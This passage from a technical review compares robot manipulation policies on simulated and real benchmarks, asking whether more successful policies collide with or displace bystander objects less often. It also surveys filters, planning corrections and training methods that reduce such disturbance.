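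In the large kitchen, X-VLA and π0.5 both completed 65% of the cluttered episodes, but about 49% of X-VLA's successes included a collision, compared with 40% of π0.5's. Success rate can't explain that difference. In the office, π0.5 succeeded more often than X-VLA (48% to 27%), but a larger share of its successes included a collision (about 17% to 11%).

Which policy ranks as safer can also depend on whether one counts collisions across all episodes or only successful ones. When Li and colleagues gave the policies harder instructions in 12 of the tasks, the weaker policy, X-VLA, collided slightly less often than π0.5 (27% of episodes against 29%, averaged over clean and cluttered scenes). But π0.5 succeeded in 58% of those episodes and X-VLA in 33%, and about 9% of π0.5's successes involved a collision, compared with about 12% of X-VLA's.

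In the tests by Hu and colleagues, π0.5's higher collision-free rate may have little to do with its success rate. On the tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 60.0% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 24.3%, but their collision-free rates were 20.0% and 19.5%. So π0.5 must have succeeded with a collision in at least 40% of episodes, while OpenVLA-OFT can have done so in at most 24.3%.

Collisions can cause failures, so a policy that avoids obstacles will look more capable in cluttered scenes even if it is no better at the task itself.

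### Eighteen policies on the same tasks

Eighteen policies on LIBERO are enough to calculate a correlation. Fan and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares the policies two at a time. A pair agrees if the policy with the higher success rate also has the higher safety rate, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Ignoring ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

The safety rate is the share of episodes that violate no applicable rule. Across all the policies and groups of tasks that shared the same starting scenes, the rank correlation (tau) between success and safety was 0.53, which is fairly high, but 78% of the pairs used to calculate it compare results from different groups of tasks. For example, one policy's results in the RoboCasa-365 kitchens are both less successful and less safe than another policy's results on a LIBERO table, mostly because of the kitchens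 rather than the policies.

Within the same group of tasks, tau fell to 0.34, so the more successful policy was also the safer one in about two thirds of pairs, compared with half if the rankings were unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.23 to 0.45 across the five groups, and the correlation was statistically significant in only two. Each of the fifteen LIBERO policies with a success rate above 90% still broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes.

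These figures combine up to eight kinds of violation. The next table covers only bystander objects displaced by at least 5 mm. The middle percentage column averages each policy's rates across the four LIBERO suites. The last column is estimated from the published breakdown of violations among successes, so it is rounded to whole percentages.

| Policy, from least to most successful | Success | Episodes with a displaced bystander | Share of successes with a displaced bystander |
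|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 6.9% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 73.2% | 10.1% | 6% |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% | 7.3% | 6% |
| π-RL-130 | 93.0% | 7.9% | 7% |
| π0 | 93.9% | 6.9% | 6% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 15.5% | 15% |
| UniVLA | 94.8% | 6.1% | 6% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 95.2% | 13.3% | 13% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 6.5% | 6% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 10% |
| SimVLA | 96.9% | 8.0% | 7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 97.1% | 7.0% | 7% |
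| RIPT-VLA | 97.1% | 8.9% | 8% |
| X-VLA | 97.2% | 7.9% | 7% |
| VLANeXt | 97.6% | 7.1% | 7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 5.8% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 6.5% | 6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 6.4% | 6% |

The rates per episode run from about 6% to 16%. Leaving out the six tasks without a bystander rule would multiply every rate by about 1.18 without changing their order.

In this table, tau between success and disturbance per episode is about −0.27. More successful policies disturbed bystanders a little less often, but two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong about 13% of the time. Tau is only about −0.1 between success and the disturbed share of successes, and roughly +0.2 between success and the number of disturbed successes. The sign therefore depends on how disturbance is measured, which is consistent with the formula above, and none of the three correlations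 is strong enough to rule out chance.

The test may also be too easy to reveal a link. Ten of the eighteen policies have success rates between 96% and 98%, and each average covers 800 episodes, so the uncertainty on a rate of 97% is about ±1.2 percentage points. Much of the ordering near the top is therefore noise, which weakens any correlation. But excluding the three policies below 90% doesn't reveal a strong relationship, because tau for the other fifteen is about −0.32, close to the value for all eighteen.

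Policies with almost the same success rate can displace bystanders at different rates. The success rates of InternVLA-M1 and π0.5 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but π0.5 displaced a bystander in 10.0% of episodes and InternVLA-M1 in 6.5%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the Spatial suite, where the rate was 23.5% for π0.5 and 7.0% for InternVLA-M1. A higher-numbered version of a policy can also disturb more than its predecessor. GR00T-N1.7 displaced bystanders more than twice as often as GR00T-N1.6 and succeeded slightly less often.

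### More success in simulated kitchens

Success rates vary much more in RoboCasa-365, so its kitchens are a better place to look for a trend. Fan and colleagues ran five of their nine kitchen policies on the same starting scenes. The middle columns cover all their safety rules, and the last column covers only bystander displacement in the 300 episodes per policy where that rule applied.

| Policy | Success | Episodes with any violation | Successes with a violation, as a share of all episodes | Share of successes with a violation | Displaced bystander |
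|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 48.0% | 20.0% | 46% | 6.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 49.0% | 24.6% | 46% | 6.3% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 48.8% | 30.4% | 47% | 5.0% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 51.1% | 31.1% | 46% | 6.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 46% | 4.7% |

The success rate almost doubled from the weakest policy to the strongest, but the share of episodes with a violation stayed close to half. The share of successes with a violation also hardly changed, so unsafe successes rose from 20% of episodes to 38%, and clean successes from 23% to 44%.

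The overall violation rate stayed flat because unsafe failures fell as unsafe successes rose. Failures with a violation made up 28% of all episodes for the weaker policy, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, and 12% for the stronger one, Xiaomi-Robotics-1. When the stronger policy broke the rules, it usually still completed the task, while the weaker one more often failed as well. Fan and colleagues conclude that a higher success rate does not make a policy safer, though it does come with more successes that are free of violations.

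Few of these violations are bystander displacements, and the last column shows no clear trend. Its rates correspond to 14 to 19 displacements in 300 episodes, and differences that small could easily be chance. The data can't distinguish a somewhat lower displacement rate from an unchanged one.

### Are the disturbances less severe?

More successful policies had lower severity scores on average. Within the same group of tasks, Fan and colleagues found a tau of −0.45 between success and the Violation Severity Index, a stronger correlation than between success and safety. But a policy can lower its index by breaking rules less often, even if its violations are no milder.

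Averaging over only the unsafe episodes avoids this problem. On LIBERO, this average was about 0.76 to 0.77 for the three policies with success rates below 90%, and 0.56 to 0.66 for the other fifteen, so the weaker policies' violations look clearly worse.

Most of that difference comes from the arm hitting itself. The index gives this contact the maximum score of 1, and it occurred in 7% to 8% of episodes for each of the three weaker policies but in less than 3% for any other policy. Without those episodes, average severity is about 0.65 to 0.66 for the three weaker policies and 0.55 to 0.65 for the rest. The small remaining difference still combines forces, tilts and displaced objects. In the kitchen results, severity does not rise or fall steadily with success, although the most successful policy in the table above had the lowest average of the five, at about 0.47.

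The distance that neighbouring objects move would measure the severity of the disturbance more directly, because the index stops rising at 10 mm. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated scenes, the more successful of two learned policies also moved neighbouring objects less, but it had more information about those objects.

### When a weak policy never reaches the clutter

Weak policies may disturb little because they get little done, in which case disturbance could rise as they improve.

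The two BEHAVIOR policies that Rasouli and colleagues reran give only weak support for this pattern. RLC met more of the sub-goals than Comet (26% against 19%) and also committed slightly more violations involving support objects. Over 200 attempts each, RLC committed 69 of these violations (0.35 per attempt) and Comet 61 (0.31), a difference that could easily be chance.

Half of the gap comes from preparing a lunch box, where RLC averaged 0.5 violations and Comet 0.1. RLC also met more of that chore's sub-goals, 48% against 30%, so it may have had more chances to drop the chopping board. Other chores don't follow this pattern. In cooking cabbage, Comet made slightly more progress and had fewer violations.

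Dividing violations by progress reverses the overall ranking. RLC committed about 1.3 support-object violations for each chore's worth of completed sub-goals, and Comet about 1.6. This measure is rough because violations can occur outside the sub-goals a robot completes, but it shows that a policy can disturb more objects per attempt even if it disturbs fewer relative to the work it completes.

The ranking for violations involving the target objects is just as fragile. Comet averaged 0.59 of these per attempt and RLC 0.53, but cooking bacon accounts for about 40% of Comet's total. Without that chore, Comet's average falls to 0.36 and RLC's stays at about 0.55. Two policies and 20 chores are too few to show how disturbance changes with capability.

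Inactivity matters much less in the tests by Fan and colleagues. They looked for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group they checked, and the highest share was 7.2%. Leaving out episodes without contact changed the safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points. However, a robot that touches the table and then stalls counts as active even if it never gets near a bystander, so this check doesn't fully rule out the problem.

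A better comparison would divide the number of disturbances by the time each arm spent within a few centimetres of a bystander object, so that a policy would not be penalised for reaching the clutter more often. The measure would need a limit on idle time, because a robot could otherwise improve its score by staying still near an object.

### Rewarding only success

Policies that become more capable through practice rewarded only for success may learn to push objects aside whenever that helps. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained RIPT-VLA this way in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They started from the published OpenVLA-OFT models and added a stage of reinforcement learning in which each attempt earned 1 for success and 0 for failure.

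For each starting scene, the policy makes eight attempts. The training algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the other seven from its own:

A_k = R_k − average of the other rewards

A positive score makes an attempt's movements more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. Suppose six of the eight attempts succeed, and three of those six push a bowl aside. Each success scores 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29, and each failure scores 0 − 6/7, or about −0.86. The algorithm reinforces the three successes that pushed the bowl as strongly as the three that left it alone.

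Training can increase or decrease disturbance. If attempts that push the bowl succeed more often than careful ones, training makes pushing more common. If pushing tends to spoil the attempt, for example by moving the bowl in front of the target, training makes it less common. The algorithm discards any group in which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because every score in it would be zero. If each attempt has a 97% chance of success, it would discard about 78% of groups. Once a policy nearly always succeeds from a given scene, it therefore gets almost no further training there, even if its successful attempts still disturb other objects.

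The results on LIBERO are consistent with a small increase in disturbance. The table shows one family of policies across two changes in training, using the same 800 episodes for each policy. The counts come from rates Fan and colleagues published, and the counts in the last column are approximate.

| Policy | Success | Episodes with a displaced bystander | Successes with a displaced bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
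| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 55 | 41 of 555 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 52 | 50 of 782 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.1% | 71 | 65 of 777 |

RIPT-VLA displaced a bystander in 8.9% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 6.5%. If the two had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. RIPT-VLA had the higher rate in all four suites, but 10 of its 19 additional episodes with a displaced bystander came from the Long suite, where it had 21 and OpenVLA-OFT had 11.

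The comparison also doesn't show that greater capability caused the increase, because RIPT-VLA did slightly worse than the policy it started from in the tests by Fan and colleagues. In their own tests, Tan and colleagues found that the extra training raised average success from 96.7% to 97.5%. At most, the results suggest that training that rewards only success can change how a policy completes a task.

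The other reinforcement-learning policy in the group, π-RL-130, displaced a bystander in 7.9% of episodes, close to the average of 8.2% for all eighteen policies. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with the policy it was trained from. Ni and colleagues' older experiments gave mixed results. With a better agent, the share of successful episodes that disturbed other objects rose from 52% to 57% in their test kitchens but fell slightly in another set of kitchens.

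The comparison between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT is more informative about capability. Both start from the same pretrained seven-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues explain that OpenVLA-OFT replaces the part of the network that outputs movements and trains it with a different loss. Success on these tasks rose by 28 percentage points, but the number of episodes with a displaced bystander hardly changed. OpenVLA-OFT displaced bystanders in slightly more successful episodes than OpenVLA did, and in far fewer failed ones.

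### Changing only the training

Most of the comparisons so far are between policies that differ in network, training data and method. Experiments that change only one part of the training are better evidence, though they test the effect of that change and not of capability in general.

Cui and colleagues trained one version of π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task and another on 500, then had the robot work around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. With more data, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. They present this as an improvement in both performance and safety.

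The improvement is small for ten times the data. If each version ran the benchmark's usual 150 episodes for such a test, the difference in collisions is about four episodes. The scoring also links success and safety, because a collision ends the episode as a failure. A policy that avoids a collision can still succeed in that episode, even if it is no better at the task. Because successful episodes never include a collision, the test can't show whether more data reduces disturbance in them.

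Three experiments from earlier sections allow disturbed successes, and they give fairly similar results:

| What changed | Success | Share of successes with a collision or disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPRO: cluttered demonstrations in place of clean ones | 24% to 55% | 34% to 31% |
| *Distracted Robot*: extra demonstrations with distractors | 47% to 65% | 30% to 26% |
| ManipulaTHOR: 45 million frames of training in place of 20 million | 73% to 83% | 57% to 57% |

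In all three cases, the success rate rose substantially, while the share of successes with a disturbance stayed the same or fell by a few percentage points. The number of successes with a disturbance or collision therefore rose. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, for example, it went from about 8 to 17 per 100 episodes. The policies in the first two cases trained on examples of robots working around other objects, which one would expect to make disturbances less common among successes.

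The effect of network size is harder to judge because the policies in the LIBERO table differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes of one network on the same demonstrations and running them from the same starting scenes.

Comparing versions of a policy saved during a single training run would test the effect of practice in the same way. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate of a small policy called QueST from about 4% to 97% within 15 rounds of training. Running the version saved after each round and measuring how far the bystander objects moved would show whether the policy first learned to reach the target through the clutter and then learned to disturb it less, or kept whatever pushes had worked the first time.

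## What reduces disturbance, and what does it cost the task?

Researchers have reduced disturbance mainly by correcting a trained policy's movements while it runs or by training the policy further with some signal about safety. Corrections have reduced collisions the most. They often raised the success rate too, because fewer collisions spoiled the task, but success fell on some long tasks. Further training on pairs of successful attempts, one careful and one careless, reduced disturbance less and hardly changed the success rate.

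### Filters

A filter sits between the policy and the arm. It checks each movement the policy outputs and changes those that would lead to a collision. A team can add a filter without retraining the policy.

Collision checks on camera data predate vision-language-action models. *Object Rearrangement Using Learned Implicit Collision Functions* (Danielczuk, Mousavian and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict from a partial 3D scan whether an object in a given position would hit the rest of the scene. A planner used the predictions to reject paths. On a real arm, the system placed 32 of 44 objects, and collisions or badly chosen positions caused 8 of the 12 failures. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) added a filter to a reinforcement learning policy that carried an object across a simulated table. When a new block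 appeared on the table, the policy collided in 32% to 100% of episodes without the filter, depending on where the block stood, and in none with it.

AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, has to find the obstacle for itself. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
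2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints give the positions of points on its surface.
3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains those points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
4. At each control step, a small optimisation finds the movement closest to the policy's own that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

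If u is the movement command and h is the gap between the ellipsoids, the optimisation is

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10·h

The constraint limits how fast the gap between the gripper and an obstacle may close. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 cm, and at up to 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm. If the gap is 1 cm and the policy commands 20 cm per second towards the obstacle and 10 cm per second sideways, the filter halves the speed towards the obstacle and doesn't change the sideways speed.

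The gap h is the control barrier function here. Such a function is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe, and some available command must always satisfy the constraint. A robot that starts with a positive gap and obeys the constraint can approach the obstacle more and more slowly but never reach it.

The proof assumes that each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. AEGIS doesn't ensure this, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of the obstacle's points furthest from the centre. On a tall bottle, some of those points may belong to the neck or the base. The filter also protects only one obstacle, and only from the gripper.

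### What AEGIS gained and lost

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, with 400 episodes in each of the four suites. These are the results when the policy could both move and rotate the gripper:

| Suite | Collision-free, π0.5 | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
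| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The averages imply that AEGIS made collision-free successes more common. Without the filter, at most 17.1% of episodes succeeded without a collision. With it, 31.1% of episodes had a collision, so at least 36.4% must have succeeded without one. The share of successes that involved a collision fell from at least 70% to at most 46%.

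It is less clear whether collision-free successes increased on the long tasks, where they made up at most 16.5% of episodes before and between 6% and 46% after. Overall success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, and that drop is probably too large to be chance.

Hu and colleagues attribute failed tasks to distribution shift, the drift into unfamiliar situations described earlier. The filter may lift the gripper over an obstacle to a height that is rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then moves erratically and fails to return to its goal. This is more likely to happen during a long task.

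In a second set of tests, where the policy could move the gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised success on the long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. With AEGIS, the policy did about equally well in both sets of tests. Without it, the policy did much better when it could rotate the gripper, so filtering could turn more successes into failures.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception. The vision-language model may identify the wrong obstacle, the detector may misplace it, or the discarded points may make the obstacle seem too small. The constraint covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can also hit things. The filter's optimisation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

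### Correcting the plan before it is finished

AEGIS acts late. In its model of the robot, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 20 cm per second, and at that speed the constraint has no effect until the gap is below 2 cm. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* that such last-moment corrections disrupt the task, so they correct the robot's plan earlier.

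Their method uses the way π0.5 generates movements. The network plans ten movements at a time by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a usable plan over ten rounds of refinement. After each round, the added software predicts the gripper's path and checks ten points along it. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the software finds the smallest change to the plan that satisfies

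B_j ≥ (1 − γ)·B_(j−1)

where B_j is the gap at point j minus a 1 cm safety margin. With γ set to 0.9, the remaining clearance may shrink by at most 90% from one point to the next. The network then refines the corrected plan, so it can adapt the other movements to the detour.

English and colleagues compared their results with the version of AEGIS that could not rotate the gripper:

| Policy | Collision-free, all suites | Success, all suites | Collision-free, long tasks | Success, long tasks |
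|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 12.8% | 35.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 79.6% | 43.8% |
| π0.5 with guided planning | 82.8% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 76.8% |

One would expect the gain on long tasks if the network can adapt to corrections made during planning. But the comparison favours the new method, partly because it took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images. Hu and colleagues name this step as the main source of AEGIS's collisions.

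The guided policy also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes in the Object suite after 300 steps, but the guided policy averaged 306 steps there and 484 in one scenario. On the long tasks with an obstacle in the path, it averaged 536 steps and succeeded in 72% of episodes. If its failed episodes had ended at Hu and colleagues' limit of 550 steps, its successes would have averaged about 531, so the limit was probably longer there too.

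The two papers may also define collisions differently. English and colleagues detect collisions from where objects end up, so their collision rate is closer to a measure of disturbance than of contact. Hu and colleagues don't say how they detect collisions. Running AEGIS with the same obstacle positions, time limit and collision check would show how much of the advantage comes from correcting the plan early.

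Guided planning still covers only the gripper. In one scenario where the obstacle forced the arm into an unusual posture, guided planning succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 88% for AEGIS.

### A second policy that steers round obstacles

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the filter's fixed rule with a small learned policy. The vision-language-action model still plans a short path. The small policy receives that path, the arm's position, and the location and size of nearby obstacles, then decides how the arm moves.

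Zou and colleagues trained the second policy with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for completing the task and staying near the planned path, and penalised it for each step with a collision. They did not penalise it for falling behind the plan's timing, so it could wait for a moving obstacle to pass. They started training in empty scenes and added obstacles later, much as Ni and colleagues added their penalty only after the agent had learned the task.

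When Zou and colleagues replaced the timing rule with a requirement that the second policy match the planned movement at every step, average success at putting household objects into a container fell from 63% to 30%.

The comparison covered five methods on three simulated tasks, each tested with still obstacles and with moving ones. One method was a filter modelled on AEGIS, in two versions. The averages below come from the published rates for the six settings, with 3,200 episodes per method in each setting. Success here means completing the task without a collision.

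| Method | Success without collision | Collision | Failure without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6% | 74% | 20% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned to avoid obstacles | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| π0.5 with filter for the gripper | 24% | 29% | 48% |
| π0.5 with filter for gripper and arm | 23% | 26% | 50% |
| π0.5 with VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% | 26% |

The filter for the gripper cut collisions by about 45 percentage points, but collision-free successes rose by only about 18 points because most of the avoided collisions became other kinds of failure. Zou and colleagues found that in these failures, small corrections near the target often spoiled the grasp, while large detours left π0.5 in positions from which it couldn't recover. The filter's collision rate was also low partly because the robot sometimes failed before it reached the moving obstacle.

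Perception errors can't explain these failures, since Zou and colleagues gave the filter exact obstacle positions. Protecting the rest of the arm hardly changed the average success rate.

Fine-tuning raised collision-free success to 48% when the robot put objects into a container among moving obstacles, but lowered it from 17% to below 1% when the robot stacked cubes among stationary obstacles. Zou and colleagues observed that the fine-tuned policies often no longer grasped objects as precisely as before. Training on demonstrations in cluttered scenes worked better in RoboPRO, where it more than doubled collision-free success.

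Unlike the filter, VLA-Stem had about 82 million simulated steps of practice, with a reward for completing the task. This practice may have made it better at the task itself as well as at avoiding obstacles. In scenes without obstacles, VLA-Stem raised success on the container task from 61% to 71%. Training a second policy in the same way, but with no penalty for collisions, would show how much of VLA-Stem's advantage comes from practice alone.

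On a real arm, VLA-Stem lowered collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from at most 20% to 47–60%. Each combination of task and obstacle type had 15 trials. An extra camera located the obstacles from printed markers, so the trials didn't test whether the system could recognise unfamiliar objects.

### Training on careful and careless successes

Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train π0.5 to favor safe successes over unsafe ones. They built 607 pairs from their repeated runs in LIBERO's Spatial suite. Each pair has one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting arrangement.

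They then trained the policy with a form of direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one of two examples. Let L be the policy's error in reproducing the movements of a run, and ΔL the difference between that error and the error of a frozen copy of the original policy. The loss is

log(1 + exp(200·[ΔL(safe) − ΔL(unsafe)])) + 20·L(safe)

At the start, both differences are zero and the first term is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error on the safe run falls by 0.005 and the error on the unsafe run rises by 0.005, the first term drops to about 0.13. The second term keeps the policy good at reproducing the safe run. Without it, the policy could lower the loss just by getting worse at reproducing the unsafe run.

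Fan and colleagues tested each version on the same 200 episodes, from starting arrangements that the training hadn't used:

| Further training | Success | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitating safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
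| Preference pairs, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

With preference pairs, the share of successful episodes that included a violation fell from about 15% to 8%. Success also fell by about two episodes in 200, which could easily be chance. But the improvement varied between training runs, with 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% of episodes free of violations. The weakest run had only seven more such episodes than the original policy.

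Imitating safe successes probably did little because 87% of the original successes were already safe, so the safe runs looked much like the full set of successful runs. The pairs show directly how a safe run differs from an unsafe one.

Nearly all of the improvement is probably a reduction in bystander disturbance. Displacement accounted for almost all the unsafe successes in the runs that supplied the pairs. In the benchmark's main results, it accounted for 98% of the violations in π0.5's unsafe successes on this suite. Fan and colleagues don't break down the test results by rule, so the exact share is unknown.

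Most of the original policy's unsafe successes came from two tasks. When the bowl stood on a small dish, the original policy had 15 unsafe successes in 20 episodes, and the three retrained policies had 5, 6 and 8. When the bowl stood beside a box of cookies, the original policy had 9, and the retrained policies had 4, 6 and 8.

The policy displaced objects less often, but average severity among the unsafe episodes fell only slightly, from about 0.71 to 0.65. The severity score stops rising at 10 mm, so it can't show whether the training prevented the largest shoves.

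The 85.0% starting point is higher than the 75.5% in the benchmark's main results for the same policy and suite. The two tests used different starting arrangements, and this one allowed 300 steps instead of 220. The extra steps can hardly explain the gap, because π0.5 succeeded in at least 99% of episodes in both tests and later movements can't undo a violation, so the starting arrangements are the more likely cause. The gain from preference training is therefore about 6 percentage points, from 85.0% to 90.8%, and measuring it from 75.5% would overstate it.

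One preference run took 53 minutes on a single graphics processor, less than half as long as the imitation runs. The labels are harder to get than the computing time, and these came from exact object positions in a simulator. Fan and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten tasks, so it is unclear whether the policy learned to be careful in general or only better routes for those tasks.

### Limiting a safety cost

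Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models. They first looked for situations in which the policies behaved unsafely and then trained the policies under a limit on a safety cost. In general form, this kind of training solves

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ limit

where E is the average over episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which failed in Ni and colleagues' kitchens, is one way to solve such a problem. Unlike Ni and colleagues, however, Zhang and colleagues started from policies that were already trained.

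According to a summary of *SafeVLA*, its method lowered the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85% on simulated tasks for a mobile robot. The cost is meant to reflect risks to the robot, people, and the surroundings, so the reduction doesn't reflect disturbed objects alone. Fan and colleagues list the thresholds behind the cost as unspecified.

Like VLA-Arena's score, a total cost depends partly on how long violations last. At one point per step, a robot that breaks a rule for 10 steps in each of 10 episodes has a cost of 100. If training shortens each violation to 2 steps, the cost falls by 80%, but the same 10 episodes still contain a violation. The published reduction therefore can't be used to calculate what share of successful episodes involved a disturbance.

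*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalising average cost can leave some violations in place or make the policy too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. The policy is trained only on the task when the robot can stay safe, and to recover when it is near an unsafe state. Compared with SafeVLA, this lowered total safety cost by 57% on average across five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 0.13. But the benchmarks combine navigation with manipulation, so the effect on bystander objects is again unclear.

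*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the results of the robot's actions and how unsafe they would be. This could let a policy learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones, if the predictions are accurate.

### When success rose with safety

A correction changes the success rate in two opposite ways. It rescues attempts that a collision would have spoiled, and it spoils others by leading the robot away from what it knows how to do:

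change in success = rescued attempts − spoiled attempts

Reducing collisions also raised task success where collisions had been causing many failures. In one SafeLIBERO scenario with an obstacle near the target, π0.5 failed all 50 attempts, but with AEGIS it succeeded in 37. The same happened in Wang and colleagues' real-robot tests, where steering the arm away from obstacles nearly doubled the number of successes.

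The AEGIS filter can improve task success without preventing every collision. In another scenario reported by English and colleagues, it raised success from 6% to 92%, but only 32% of episodes were collision-free. At least 60% of episodes therefore succeeded despite a collision. The filter may have softened or delayed the collisions enough for the robot to finish.

Success rates fell or stayed level where the policy already rarely failed. Fan and colleagues' policy already succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, so further training could hardly raise that figure. In Spalter and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered policy always reached its goal, even when it hit the block on the way. With the filter, it still always reached its goal in two of the three layouts, but it succeeded in only 83% of episodes when the block stood directly in its path.

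Much of this trade-off arises because ordinary success rates count episodes with a collision as full successes. With the block in its path, Spalter and colleagues' policy collided in every episode when it ran without the filter. Adding the filter lowered ordinary success from 100% to 83% but raised collision-free success from zero to 83%. Ni and colleagues' two-stage penalty also slightly lowered ordinary success while raising success without disturbance.

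Avoiding disturbance still conflicts with completing the task when the robot has to touch objects around the target. AEGIS keeps the gripper away from the obstacle it has identified, so it can't allow a gentle push that would make room for the fingers. SafeLIBERO doesn't test this, because it adds obstacles to tasks that the robot could already do without them.
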